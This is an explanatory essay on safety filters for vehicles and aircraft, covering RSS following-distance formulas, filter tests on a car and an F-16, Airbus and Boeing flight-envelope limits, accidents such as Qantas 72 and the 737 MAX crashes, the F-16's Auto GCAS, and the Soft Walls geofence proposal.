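So far the obstacle has stood still. In traffic, the margin depends on what other drivers do, and the filter has to assume something about them. Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance systems, published a set of such assumptions in 2017 under the name Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The best-known rule gives the minimum distance to the car in front:

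*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)²/(2*b*) − *w*²/(2*c*)

Here *v* is the speed of the following car and *w* that of the car in front. The formula covers the worst case, in which the front car brakes as hard as any car can, at *c*. The following car takes *ρ* seconds to respond, accelerates at *a* in the meantime, and then brakes at only *b*. The last two terms are the two stopping distances, and a negative result counts as zero.

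Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, with *ρ* = 0.5 seconds, *a* = 2, *b* = 6 and *c* = 8 m/s². The distance is 10 + 0.25 + 36.75 − 25, or 22 metres. If the designer assumes the following car brakes at only 4 m/s², the distance rises to about 40 metres. For a stationary obstacle the last term disappears and the distance is 47 metres, so under RSS the car in the earlier example, at 45 metres, should already be braking.

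A car that keeps its distance may accelerate or brake freely within its limits. Once it is too close, it must make the prescribed "proper response" described in *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), which here means braking at *b* or harder. A similar formula covers the gap to the side. According to *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026), RSS treats a situation as dangerous only when both gaps are too small. This is why cars can pass each other closely in adjacent lanes.

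RSS guarantees only that a car following it will not cause a collision. The car may still be in one, as *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) makes explicit. The proof also requires other road users to follow the rules, as *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) notes. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) compares being hit by a reckless driver who cuts in front to being hit by a comet, because the car is not responsible in either case.

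*Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) calls it unrealistic to expect every driver to follow the rules exactly at all times. That is true, and a passenger hurt in a crash gets little comfort from knowing that the other driver was to blame. But it's hard to see how a rule could guarantee more than that the car won't be to blame, since a car boxed in on a motorway cannot escape every lorry that swerves. That guarantee is probably more useful to courts and insurers than to passengers.

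The formula's parameters also reflect a judgement about how badly other people drive. According to *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020), assuming the worst of everyone would be safe but not very useful, and would slow traffic and annoy other drivers. The paper describes the parameters as setting a "culturally sensitive balance between safety and usefulness".

The formula can fail when given less pessimistic numbers. It compares only the places where the two vehicles come to rest, but *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) shows that the gap can be smallest while both are still moving, at the moment their speeds match. Suppose a car at 30 m/s brakes at 8 m/s² behind a lorry at 20 m/s that brakes at 4 m/s². With response time ignored, entering the lorry's real braking gives a minimum distance of 6.25 metres. But the car closes 12.5 metres on the lorry before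 their speeds match, so it would hit the lorry. Entering a braking figure for the lorry at least as high as the car's own avoids the problem but requires a longer gap.

### Where filters fail

Every safety filter relies on sensor measurements, and random noise in them can be enough to make it fail. In *The Space-Time Transform* (2026), a simulated system with standard barrier filters and noisy readings stayed safe in only 64 per cent of runs. Adding a buffer to the boundary raised this to 100 per cent, although the commands still jittered. Smoothing the readings before they reached the filter lowered it to zero, because the present command no longer appeared in the condition the filter was checking, so the filter could not correct anything.

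**The model of the vehicle.** The braking example assumes a dry road. If rain cuts the car's braking to 4 m/s², the car needs 50 metres to stop but has only 45. The filter still calculates a margin of 11.7 metres, and the car hits the obstacle at about 23 km/h even if the driver brakes fully at once.

Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, simulated how errors in the value for road grip affect a filter that uses it to keep a car on a track. On a surface with a friction coefficient of 0.92, the car stayed on the track in every run when the filter had the right value. It left the track in about 40 per cent of runs when the value was wrong by 0.20, and in roughly 90 per cent when it was wrong by 0.30.

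On that surface, it made little difference whether the filter assumed too much grip or too little. When it assumed too little, it intervened so much that its cautious commands could take the car off the track. On a more slippery surface, with a friction coefficient of 0.72, overestimating the grip was worse. The car left the track in 73 per cent of runs when the filter's estimate was 0.20 too high, and in 17 per cent when it was 0.20 too low. A designer who is unsure of the grip should therefore lean towards a low estimate on slippery roads, but can't assume that every road is icy.

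A filter can protect a vehicle only while a safe manoeuvre is still possible. If a pedestrian steps out 25 metres ahead of the car in the example, *h* is −8.3 metres. With *α* at 1, the rule requires braking of 8.5 m/s², which is more than the car can deliver. Even with full braking, the car reaches the pedestrian at 10 m/s. Autoware has a status for this situation, in which the stopping manoeuvre has failed and the vehicle "is still in an unsafe condition".

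Two rules can also conflict. In *Polytope Volume Monitoring Problem* (2025), a simulated vehicle had to satisfy several barrier rules at once, and the usual filter left it stuck at the obstacles in two of three cases. Hobbs and colleagues describe aircraft designs that deal with the most urgent danger first, so an aircraft might climb away from a hillside even if that takes it into forbidden airspace. That order seems right, but someone has to choose it in advance.

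**Excess caution.** According to research reviewed in *Improving Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues, 2025), driverless cars tend to hesitate at junctions, which can lead human drivers to hit them from behind. So a filter that always favours stopping does not necessarily make traffic safer.

Even a justified intervention can cause a mission to fail. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) tested learned navigation software for drones under a supervisor that took over temporarily when it detected a risk of collision. Of the missions that would otherwise have succeeded, about 47 per cent failed with ordinary software and about 24 per cent failed with the best of the versions designed for interruptions. Part of the difficulty was that the software had to resume from wherever the supervisor had left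 the drone.

### Tests on a car and a fighter jet

Sahin and colleagues also put their filter on a full-size electric car. In each cycle, the filter scores 129 possible commands. Of those that keep the car recoverable, it applies the one nearest to the driver's request. If none qualifies, a recovery program takes over. The researchers asked a professional driver to try to leave a marked oval on a dry test surface, at speeds of up to 75 km/h and accelerations close to 1 *g*. The car stayed inside the oval in every session.

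The filter changed the driver's command 84 per cent of the time. This rose to 99 per cent near the edge of the recoverable region, where the filter usually steered the opposite way from the driver, and fell to 15 per cent in the safest tenth of the driving. The driver was trying to crash through the limits, so these figures are a poor guide to how often the filter would change an ordinary driver's commands.

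The filter's effect on performance is harder to measure. Sahin and colleagues had an automatic racing controller drive timed laps with three versions of the filter, trained on different tracks. Average lap times ranged from 17.85 to 18.43 seconds, a spread of about 3 per cent, so a filter trained on other tracks was about as fast as one trained on the test track. Measuring how much filtering itself slows the car would require a comparison with unfiltered laps. This was impossible in simulation because the controller, which they had deliberately tuned badly, left the track every time without a filter.

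The car results also do not resolve the grip problem. On a surface with a friction coefficient of 0.92, the team tested assumed values from 0.80 to 1.00, a range in which the simulations had predicted no failures. The filter tracks the car's centre of gravity, so a wheel could cross the line without counting as a violation. The team treats the estimate of what is recoverable as uncertified because it comes from a neural network.

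Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, report what they believe is the first use of control barrier functions on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft. The aircraft was the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16, and the five flights took place in September 2024. Instead of choosing the nearest safe command, their filter mixes the pilot's command with that of a backup manoeuvre, a level turn through 180 degrees:

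command = (1 − *λ*) × pilot + *λ* × backup

The backup's share, *λ*, is close to zero when the margin is large and rises to 1 as the margin runs out. In one test, the pilot tried to fly the jet above 22,700 feet and then below 18,700 feet, but the jet stayed between those altitudes.

The filter passed all 14 test points, but with some flaws. When the pilot pulled hard on the stick, the load on the aircraft exceeded its 4 *g* limit by a fraction of a *g*, because the filter capped the command using a simplified model of how the aircraft would respond. Near the height limits, the jet bobbed up and down as the backup counteracted the pilot's commands. Giving the backup more control would have damped this motion, but the team wanted the pilot to keep some. The filter also began to act well above the minimum height, which reduced the airspace the pilot could use.

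In some of the tests the jet lost speed rapidly. The filter enforced limits on height, position and load, but its model left out airspeed because the filter did not control the throttle. *When are safety filters safe?* (Choi, Tomlin and colleagues, 2025) analyses the general problem that a filter can enforce every limit it was given while some other quantity goes out of control. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on the jet's pitch and on its angle to the airflow. These would probably help with the speed, but each new limit could conflict with the others.

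## Flight limits and automatic ground avoidance

Airliners have had something like a safety filter since 1988, when the Airbus A320 entered service. The A320 is fly-by-wire, which means the pilot's sidestick sends signals to computers that move the control surfaces. Part of the software, called envelope protection, keeps the aircraft within set limits of speed, angle and load. Boeing's fly-by-wire airliners have limits too, but a pilot who pushes or pulls hard enough can go past them. Pilots and engineers have argued over the two designs for decades.

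### The limits on an Airbus

When its systems are working, an A320 flies in "normal law". A control law is the rule that turns a movement of the stick into a response from the aircraft. *A320 Protections* (AF330, 2015), a post on a pilots' forum, quotes the manual's limits on load and pitch. The bank and speed figures below come from FlyByWire, a group that builds a detailed A320 simulator.

| Quantity | Hard limit in normal law |
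|---|---|
| Load factor | +2.5 g to −1 g with flaps and slats retracted, +2 g to 0 g otherwise |
| Pitch | 30° nose up (25° with full flaps) and 15° nose down; the nose-up limit falls by 5° at low speed |
| Bank | 67°, or 40° when the overspeed protection is active |
| Speed | About 16 knots above the maximum operating speed, with the stick held fully forward |
| Angle of attack | A maximum that varies with weight and flap setting |

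Load factor is the wings' lift divided by the aircraft's weight. It is 1 g in straight and level flight, and at 2.5 g a passenger feels two and a half times as heavy as usual. Certification rules require an airliner's structure to take 2.5 g without lasting damage and 1.5 times that load without breaking, so the 2.5 g limit keeps the pilot within the loads the maker has shown to be harmless. The 67° bank limit follows from the load limit, because the load factor in a level turn is 1/cos(bank angle), which is just over 2.5 at 67°.

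Angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. A larger angle gives more lift until the airflow breaks away from the wing and much of the lift disappears, which is a stall. In ordinary flight, pulling the stick back requests a load factor. Once the angle of attack passes a threshold, the stick commands the angle itself, as the US accident investigator, the NTSB, explains in its 2010 report on US Airways Flight 1549:

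angle = threshold + *s* × (maximum − threshold)

Here *s* is 0 with the stick released and 1 with it fully back. If the threshold is 12° and the maximum is 17°, releasing the stick gives 12°, pulling it halfway back gives 14.5°, and pulling it fully back gives 17°. Another function, alpha floor, can add engine thrust automatically.

Airbus argues mainly that this design lets a frightened pilot use all of the aircraft's performance without having to judge its limits by feel. If a mountain appears ahead, Airbus (2023) tells crews to pull the stick fully back "without any limitation" and rely on the protection. In an aircraft without it, the pilot has to pull hard enough to clear the mountain without stalling, probably with a stall warning going off.

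### When the limits drop out

Flight computers can't enforce a limit on something they can't measure. Airbus (2023) states that the normal-law protections survive any single failure but that some or all may be lost after several. FlyByWire's *Normal Law Protections in the A320* describes how control degrades in stages. Certain double or triple failures put the aircraft into alternate law. Direct law, in which the control surfaces follow the stick directly, mainly takes effect after two or three of the inertial units have failed. If all electrical power is lost, the pilot still has the trim wheel and the rudder pedals.

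In alternate law the software still limits the load factor, but at low speed it only nudges the nose down, and a pilot who keeps pulling back can stall the aircraft. Removing a limit seems right when the data behind it are doubtful, but the crew then loses that protection just when their instruments are least reliable.

Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330, was over the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 when ice blocked its airspeed probes. The autopilot disconnected and the controls changed to alternate law. The pilot flying pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled, and kept pulling for most of the fall. All 228 people on board died. French investigators said the crew may have shared a common belief that the aircraft could not stall, which would have made the stall warning seem false.

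Airbus's advice to pull fully back therefore has an exception. If a stall warning sounds, the crew must immediately start the stall recovery by lowering the nose, because the aircraft may have left normal law. A pilot near the ground has to know whether to pull back or lower the nose, and the right choice depends on a mode that may have changed seconds earlier.

Normal law isn't perfect either. The European regulator, EASA (2020), reported that analysis and laboratory tests had shown weakened angle-of-attack protection on the A320neo in certain configurations and manoeuvres. No crew had met the problem in service. The remedy included restricting the aircraft's centre-of-gravity range.

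### Boeing's soft limits

On the Boeing 777 and 787, the software makes the control column heavier as the speed drops towards a stall and stops the pilot from trimming the extra force away. If the pilot banks past about 35 degrees, the control wheel pushes back. The pilot can overcome both forces with enough effort. The 777 also has a switch that disconnects the main flight computers.

Boeing designs its aircraft to give the pilot final authority. Supporters of this approach argue that engineers cannot foresee every emergency, and that a crew about to hit something may prefer to exceed a limit and damage the aircraft. They often cite China Airlines Flight 006, a Boeing 747 that rolled over and dived some 30,000 feet towards the Pacific in February 1985. The crew pulled out at around 5 g, twice what the structure was certified to take without lasting damage. They landed at San Francisco with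 parts of the tail missing, and everyone survived. A hard limit at 2.5 g would have made the pull-out longer and perhaps impossible.

But a hard limit on bank might also have kept the 747 from rolling over. Pilots do sometimes break aircraft with their control inputs. In November 2001, the first officer of an American Airlines Airbus A300, an older type without fly-by-wire, pushed the rudder pedals back and forth so hard after take-off from New York that the tail fin came off. The crash killed 265 people, including five on the ground.

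Airbus reports that accidents involving loss of control in flight have fallen by 89 per cent for the latest generations of airliners with envelope protection. Newer aircraft also have better displays and better-trained crews, which may account for part of the drop. The figure is little help in comparing hard limits with soft ones, because Airbus includes the 777 and 787, which have soft limits, among the aircraft that now have envelope protection.

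Crews probably stray towards a stall or a steep bank far more often than they need to pull more than 2.5 g, so hard limits should save more aircraft than they lose if the sensor data are right. The case for soft limits is strongest when those data are wrong.

### US Airways 1549

The flight that landed on the Hudson River in January 2009 had good data and a working flight limit. After geese disabled both engines, Captain Chesley Sullenberger started the auxiliary power unit, a small turbine in the tail, well before the crew would have reached that step in the checklist. The NTSB found that without that power the aircraft would have dropped out of normal law, the control mode that provides its stall protection.

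The aircraft needed that protection because, over the last 200 feet, it was 15 to 19 knots below the lowest speed that gives a proper margin above the stall. Sullenberger believed he was keeping a safe margin, and the automatic low-speed warning probably did not sound because ground-proximity alerts took priority over it. The angle-of-attack protection was active from 150 feet down to the water. Sullenberger pulled the stick back progressively below 100 feet and held it fully back for the last 50, and the aircraft did not stall.

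The aircraft also didn't raise its nose as far as it could have. The angle of attack at touchdown was between 13 and 14 degrees, and the maximum for that weight and flap setting was 17.5. Investigation material quoted in *Sully's Flare on the Hudson*, a thread on a pilots' forum, attributes this to a damping term in the protection, which weakened the captain's nose-up commands. The term counters a phugoid, a slow oscillation in which an aircraft trades height for speed and back again. According to the FAA's accident summary, *Airbus SAS A320-214*, the protection "inhibited the flare", the raising of the nose that softens a landing.

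The aircraft came down at 750 feet per minute on a path 3.4 degrees below horizontal, steeper than Airbus's ditching target of half a degree. The impact damaged the rear fuselage and let water in, but all 155 people aboard survived.

It is hard to say how much the missing 3.5 degrees mattered. The NTSB wrote that the aircraft had given its maximum performance for its weight and configuration, which is hard to reconcile with an unused margin. It attributed the hard touchdown to low speed. In 11 of 12 usable simulator runs of the ditching, the aircraft ended on a path between 1.5 and 3.6 degrees below horizontal, even though the pilots knew what was coming. The exception was flown by an Airbus test pilot who arrived fast, levelled off a few feet above the water and let the aircraft slow down. The simulated aircraft presumably had the same software, so these runs can't isolate the effect of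 the damping, but they suggest that speed mattered more than the last few degrees.

William Langewiesche argued in *Fly by Wire* (2009) that the control system deserved much of the credit for the outcome, but Sullenberger said the book overstated the system's importance. The accident supports the idea of a limit, and the sensors performed well. If there was a fault, it was a small one in how the software blended the pilot's commands with its own damping. Airbus's training courses also did not mention that the protection could weaken a pull on the stick, and the NTSB recommended that they should.

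### Qantas 72

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when its nose suddenly dropped. The captain pulled back on the sidestick, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds. It reached 8.4 degrees nose down and lost 650 feet. Less than three minutes later it pitched down again, more gently. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and 9 of the 12 crew were hurt, many of them because they were not wearing seat belts and hit the ceiling.

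The Australian Transport Safety Bureau traced the dive to one of three units that supply air and motion data. The unit had begun to mislabel its output, so the flight computers received brief angle-of-attack readings of about 50 degrees, far higher than any airliner's in cruise.

To guard against false spikes, the computers compared readings from the three units. When one jumped away from the others, they ignored it and used the last good values for 1.2 seconds, then went back to live data. If a second spike arrived just as the 1.2 seconds ran out, the computers accepted it. On Flight 72 this happened twice, and the software responded to a stall that did not exist by ordering up to 10 degrees of nose-down elevator.

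The fault was in how the software checked its sensors. The A330 and the related A340 had flown more than 28 million hours without another such dive, and Airbus rewrote the check. The override was also a weakness, because the captain couldn't counter the command while it lasted. A soft limit would have let him resist sooner, though probably not soon enough to protect the people who were standing.

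In November 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack vanes on a Lufthansa A321 flying from Bilbao to Munich froze at nearly the same value during the climb. The computers rejected the third vane, which was the only one still working. The stall protection then pushed the nose down, and the aircraft descended at up to 4,000 feet per minute. The pilots could level off only by holding the stick well back. After talking to engineers on the ground, they switched off one of the air data units, which put the aircraft into alternate law, a control mode without that protection. EASA soon ordered a similar procedure for A320-family crews. This override is awkward because pilots have to disable part of the aircraft's instruments to get control back.

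### The 737 MAX

In the Boeing 737, cables connect the control column to the elevators, whereas the 777 is fly-by-wire. The larger engines on the 737 MAX made it tend to pitch up more readily at high angles of attack. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilted the whole horizontal tail to bring the nose down.

MCAS acted when the flaps were up, the autopilot was off and one angle-of-attack sensor gave a high reading. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but the software used only one on each flight. Each activation could move the tail by 2.5 degrees, roughly half of the available nose-down travel, in a little over nine seconds. If the pilot used the trim switches on the control column to move the tail back, MCAS stopped, waited five seconds and started again.

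On Lion Air Flight 610, in October 2018, the sensor read about 21 degrees too high. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times before handing control to the first officer, who trimmed less. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, in March 2019, the reading jumped to about 75 degrees shortly after take-off. The crew followed Boeing's new advice and cut off electric power to the trim, but the aircraft was flying so fast that air loads made the manual trim wheel too hard to turn. They switched the power back on, MCAS moved the tail again, and the aircraft crashed, killing 157 people.

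In principle, the crews could override the software at any time. The evening before the Lion Air crash, different pilots had flown the same aircraft with the same fault. A third pilot in the cockpit suggested cutting the power to the trim, and they did so and landed safely. But Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. It had also assumed that a crew would recognise the problem and react within about four seconds, taking little account of the alarms that a faulty sensor sets off at the same time. On older 737s, pulling the column back stops the trim from running nose-down, but it did not stop MCAS.

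In these crashes both the sensing and the override failed. Boeing kept MCAS when regulators let the MAX fly again from late 2020, but changed how it works. MCAS now compares the two sensors and stays off if they disagree, acts only once for each high reading, and cannot move the tail further than the pilot can counter by pulling back on the column.

The two crashes count against the view that soft limits are safe simply because a pilot can override them. An override that requires the pilot to diagnose the fault, find two switches and then turn a wheel against heavy loads is much weaker than one that only requires pulling the column. In *Failsafe?*, a law thesis written before either crash, Hochman (2016) argued that pilot certification had to catch up with cockpit automation and that the industry had little motivation to improve training.

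### The F-16's automatic pull-up

A pilot can stay within all of these limits and still fly a controllable aircraft into a hillside. A dive at 10 degrees and 250 knots, for example, breaks no limit on pitch, speed or load. The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is designed to prevent such crashes. On its *Auto GCAS* page, Lockheed Martin, one of the system's developers, attributes 26 per cent of the Air Force's aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to flying controllable aircraft into the ground.

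Pilots usually fly into the ground because they are disoriented, distracted or unconscious after a hard turn, which drains blood from the brain. A pilot who blacks out this way is unconscious for 12 seconds on average and needs another 15 to recover, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025). Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* describes a student who passed out in a turn of more than 8 g. His F-16 fell from over three miles to under 4,400 feet while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. The jet was less than four seconds from the ground when the automatic ground avoidance system acted.

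Auto GCAS runs in the background throughout the flight:

1. It finds the aircraft's position, using GPS among other sources, and looks up the height of the surrounding ground in a digital terrain map.
2. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up now.
3. As that path gets close to the terrain, two chevrons on the pilot's head-up display move towards each other.
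4. If the pilot does nothing and the path is about to touch the ground, the system takes control, rolls the wings level and pulls 5 g.
5. Once the aircraft is climbing clear, the pilot gets control back.

A rough calculation shows how late this can be. At a constant speed *v*, pulling out of a dive of angle *θ* at *n* times gravity uses up a height of about

*v*²(1 − cos *θ*) / ((*n* − 1)*g*)

An F-16 diving at 60 degrees and 250 m/s (about 490 knots) loses about 800 metres (2,600 feet) of altitude in a 5 g pull-up. If it has to roll upright first, it loses about another 220 metres for each second the roll takes. In two rescues over Nevada that Popular Science describes, the automatic ground-avoidance system took over at about 2,600 and 4,000 feet above the ground. Both pilots regained consciousness during the pull-up and helped complete it.

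### Three rules in order

The designers gave Auto GCAS three rules and ranked them, as Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, set out:

1. Do no harm to the pilot or the aircraft.
2. Do not impede the mission.
3. Avoid collisions with the ground.

*The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, the FAA VAIL Project's guide to an open-source civil version, explains why the system's purpose, preventing ground collisions, is the last of its three rules. Under the first rule, the system switches itself off if it can't confirm which way up the aircraft is, because pulling in the wrong direction would cause the crash it was meant to prevent. The second rule, against interfering with the pilot, comes before the third because pilots turn off a system that keeps interfering, which leaves them unprotected. The abstract of *Automatic Ground Collision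 Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test*, a paper on the F-16 system, also ranks preventing nuisances above recovering the aircraft.

The developers had pilots fly towards terrain and pull up when they reached the limit of their comfort, to find out what they would count as a nuisance. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which helped show whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to. Earlier systems had measured danger by height above the ground, but these tests measured it in seconds before impact, and the time limit was about the same for any aircraft. Lyons and colleagues use the term "nuisance budget" for the time between when a pull-up stops being a nuisance and when it is too late to work. A test pilot quoted in Aviation Today (2018) put this at 1.5 seconds, or about 325 metres in the 60-degree dive above.

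Because the system waits this long, some crashes will still happen. Its target was to prevent up to 98 per cent of the accidents in the historical record.

Testing also shaped the override. NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, recounts that pilots at first insisted on being able to override the pull-up at any time. But test flights showed that even a slight push the wrong way for 0.3 seconds could make the aircraft lose hundreds of feet of altitude. The engineers therefore locked the pilot out of roll and yaw during the manoeuvre. The pilot could still pull harder, and could cancel the manoeuvre by pressing a paddle switch on the stick or pushing the stick with 19 pounds of force. A disoriented pilot might nudge the stick by mistake but is much less likely to push it that hard. Pilots can also switch the system off before they need it.

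### What the record amounts to

According to Shapiro, flight testing ended in 2010 after 1,670 automatic pull-ups on 103 flights without a failure. The Air Force began installing the system in its F-16 fleet in September 2014. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that it saved two pilots within four months, while two others died in F-16s that hit the ground or the sea in November and December of that year.

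Lockheed Martin now credits Auto GCAS with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. The Aviationist cites a 2022 Air Force total of 12 F-16s and three F-22s saved. In 2016, the Air Force expected the system to save 10 lives and upwards of 14 aircraft over the remaining life of the F-16, so it has already exceeded the forecast for lives and come close to the one for aircraft. The FAA VAIL Project states that F-16s with Auto GCAS had no ground collisions of this kind in more than eight years of service.

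Counting an activation as a save means judging that the pilot would otherwise have crashed. There is little doubt when the pilot was unconscious and four seconds from the ground, but more when the pilot was disoriented and might have looked up in time. However, investigators have the head-up display recordings, and because the system waits until almost the last moment, few of these pilots can have had much time left.

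Unwanted activations are harder to assess because published accounts usually count only the saves. The 15 test pilots whom Lyons and colleagues interviewed trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms, but they had worked closely with it and may not be typical. A U.S. Air Force test squadron is working on fixes for problems found in the field. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (Altunkaya and Ozkol, 2025) argues that researchers still haven't dealt properly with unwanted activations.

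Lyons and colleagues also worried about pilots who trust the system too much. The chevrons show how close the aircraft is to an automatic pull-up, so a pilot could use them to fly lower and harder than before. The engineers assumed when they designed Auto GCAS that nobody would do this.

The Air Force was convinced enough to add the system to other aircraft, including the F-35. The US Navy's F/A-18E/F Super Hornets and EA-18G Growlers have only had a system that warns of approaching terrain. The Navy acknowledged in its 2026 budget request that an automatic system could have prevented several fatal crashes over two decades. It will begin installing one on both types, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*.

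### Could an airliner do the same?

Airliners already have most of the parts needed for automatic ground avoidance. They carry terrain maps and computers that warn of a collision, and fly-by-wire types have computers that can move the controls. After the Germanwings crash, aerospace engineering professor Richard Anderson argued in AVweb's *The Uncrashable Airplane Is Within Reach* that most airliners would probably need only new software. The test pilot quoted by Aviation Today also expected airliners to get the system before long. Boeing and Airbus said in 2018 that they had no plans to add it in the near future.

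Two accidents show what an automatic pull-up could add to a warning. In July 2010 the captain of an Airblue A321 flew into hills near Islamabad despite repeated terrain alerts and a worried first officer, killing 152 people. In May 2012 the crew of a Sukhoi Superjet carrying 45 people on a demonstration flight in Indonesia switched off the terrain warning, apparently thinking the map was wrong, and hit a mountain. An automatic system would probably have saved the A321. It might not have saved the Superjet, because the crew could have switched it off for the same reason.

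The F-16's ground avoidance system would not transfer easily to airliners. A fighter can climb steeply enough to get over almost anything, but a heavy airliner that has used up its spare speed may manage a climb of only a few degrees. If the slope ahead is steeper than that, it has to turn. The FAA VAIL Project's design for slower aircraft therefore compares at least three escapes: straight up, climbing left and climbing right. *Multi-Path Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System for Performance Limited Aircraft* (2019) describes Air Force flight tests of the same approach. But an airliner needs to start its escape earlier than a fighter, which makes unnecessary activations harder to avoid, and every pull-up in busy airspace risks a conflict with other traffic.

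A false activation on an airliner could also injure dozens of people, as a few seconds of unexpected pitching did on Qantas 72. An F-16 pilot wears a harness and expects violent manoeuvres, but people in an airliner cabin may be standing. Position data have also become less reliable. Jamming and fake GPS signals near war zones have already set off false terrain warnings on airliners.

The software would also have to recognise when a pilot intends to land or ditch. Pilots usually land at a runway that is on the software's map, but Flight 1549 ditched in a river. Its ground-proximity system gave 15 alerts in the last 300 feet above the water, and a simple automatic version would have tried to pull up even though the aircraft lacked the thrust to climb. Under the rule to do no harm, the software should not intervene when no escape path exists, and its designers would have to prove that it never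 intervenes in that situation.

The benefit would probably also be smaller than on the F-16. Airline pilots seldom black out, there are two of them, and terrain warnings have already made this kind of accident much rarer among airliners. An equally good system would therefore make fewer rescues for each false pull-up.

Anderson had deliberate crashes in mind. Preventing those would mean removing the F-16's override, because a pilot who wants to hit a mountain will press the paddle switch. He points out that the computer would also need authority over the engines and fuel, since an aircraft without thrust comes down whatever its software does. The crew would then be unable to shut down an engine, the problem described earlier, and pilots in another incident like Qantas 72 would have no way to stop the computer. A system that the crew can override is much easier to defend. It would not stop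 a murderous pilot, but it would protect disoriented and distracted pilots, who are the ones Auto GCAS has been saving.

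## Zones a vehicle will not enter

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Edward Lee, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed Soft Walls, a system to stop pilots from crashing deliberately. It would turn an airliner away from city centres, nuclear power stations and other likely targets, whatever the person at the controls did. Soft Walls was a strict form of geofence, a boundary, stored as coordinates, that a vehicle warns about or will not cross. Geofences have since become common on drones, and Sweden and California have tried them on roads, but few are as hard to get past as Soft Walls was meant to be.

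### Soft Walls

Under Lee's plan, an airliner would carry a database of forbidden zones and compare it with its position, using GPS and its own gyroscopes. A pilot on a normal route would never notice the system. Near a zone, the pilot would get an alert and then feel a push, as if from a strong wind. If the zone was on the left and the pilot banked left, the computers would add bank to the right, and more as the boundary got closer. In Space Daily's *Keeping Hijacked Planes At Bay* (2003), Lee says the aircraft would eventually fly straight even with the pilot holding full left.

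Flying straight avoids the zone only if it is off to one side. If it is dead ahead, the system has to turn the aircraft against the pilot's command. The filter that Singletary and colleagues tested on an F-16 can fly the aircraft straight or turn it, because it blends the pilot's command with the command from a backup manoeuvre.

Suppose the pilot commands a full left bank and the backup manoeuvre requires a full right bank. If *λ*, the backup's share of the combined command, is a quarter, the jet banks left half as far as the pilot asked. At a half, the two commands cancel and the jet flies straight, as in Lee's description. At three-quarters, it banks right.

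The backup's share depends on the margin:

*λ* = e^(−*βh*)

Here *h* is the smallest margin the aircraft would have during its escape turn, and *β* determines how early the backup takes effect. For a geofence, the team measured the margin as a time to the boundary. If *β* were 0.1 per second, the backup's share would be 5 per cent at a margin of 30 seconds and 37 per cent at 10 seconds, and would exceed half below about 7 seconds.

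In one of the 2024 tests, the pilot flew the F-16 straight at an invisible boundary. The filter banked the jet until it was flying alongside the boundary. The pilot then tried for about 25 seconds to roll hard toward the forbidden side, but the filter had almost full control and kept the jet parallel to the boundary. In another test, the filter gave control back when the pilot turned away, then intervened again when the pilot made a second attempt. The F-16's pilot could disengage the system, unlike the pilot of Lee's airliner.

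An airliner would need far more room. An aircraft heading straight for a boundary must start turning at least one turning radius away from it. The radius is *v*²/(*g* tan *φ*), where *φ* is the bank angle. At 30 degrees of bank, the radius is 11 km at 250 m/s and just under 3 km at 250 knots, a common speed limit at low altitude. Reagan National Airport is only about 5 km from the White House, so the buffer would have to shrink as aircraft slowed down, and ordinary arrivals would still pass close to the boundary.

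Lee ruled out both a radio link and an off switch. He pointed out that if controllers on the ground could fly a hijacked airliner, as others had proposed, hijackers could attack the link or take over the ground station. In his white paper, quoted in Salon's *A no-fly zone for terrorism*, he concludes that the surest way to make the system work is to "prohibit override in any form".

### Lee's critics

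An airline pilot quoted in Salon under a false name could accept software that prevents a stall, but not software that "takes navigation into its own hands". The distinction is reasonable, because a stall limit follows from how the wing behaves, which a manufacturer can measure, whereas a no-fly zone reflects someone's judgement about which places on the ground matter most. Lee himself said that where to place the zones is partly a political and ethical question. Salon imagined residents lobbying to have their own streets included, leaving poorer neighbourhoods as the permitted places to crash.

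Critics asked what would happen if a crew needed to land inside a zone. Lee answered that no emergency could justify landing on Fifth Avenue, and that it would be better to lose the aircraft and everyone aboard. He is probably right about Fifth Avenue, but a zone has to be much wider than a street. US Airways Flight 1549 ditched in the Hudson beside midtown Manhattan with almost no thrust. A zone around Manhattan would have covered that stretch of river, and the system would have tried to turn an aircraft that had no height to spare. Lee also conceded that the software might feed more fuel to a burning engine to steer around a zone.

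Two aircraft might also be about to collide when the only way out leads into a zone. According to *Force field to repel hijacked planes*, Lee replied that the pilot would keep "fine-grain control" and could still dodge. That works in the outer part of the buffer, where the push is weak. At the point where steering full left only keeps the aircraft flying straight, the pilot can't turn left into the zone to avoid the collision.

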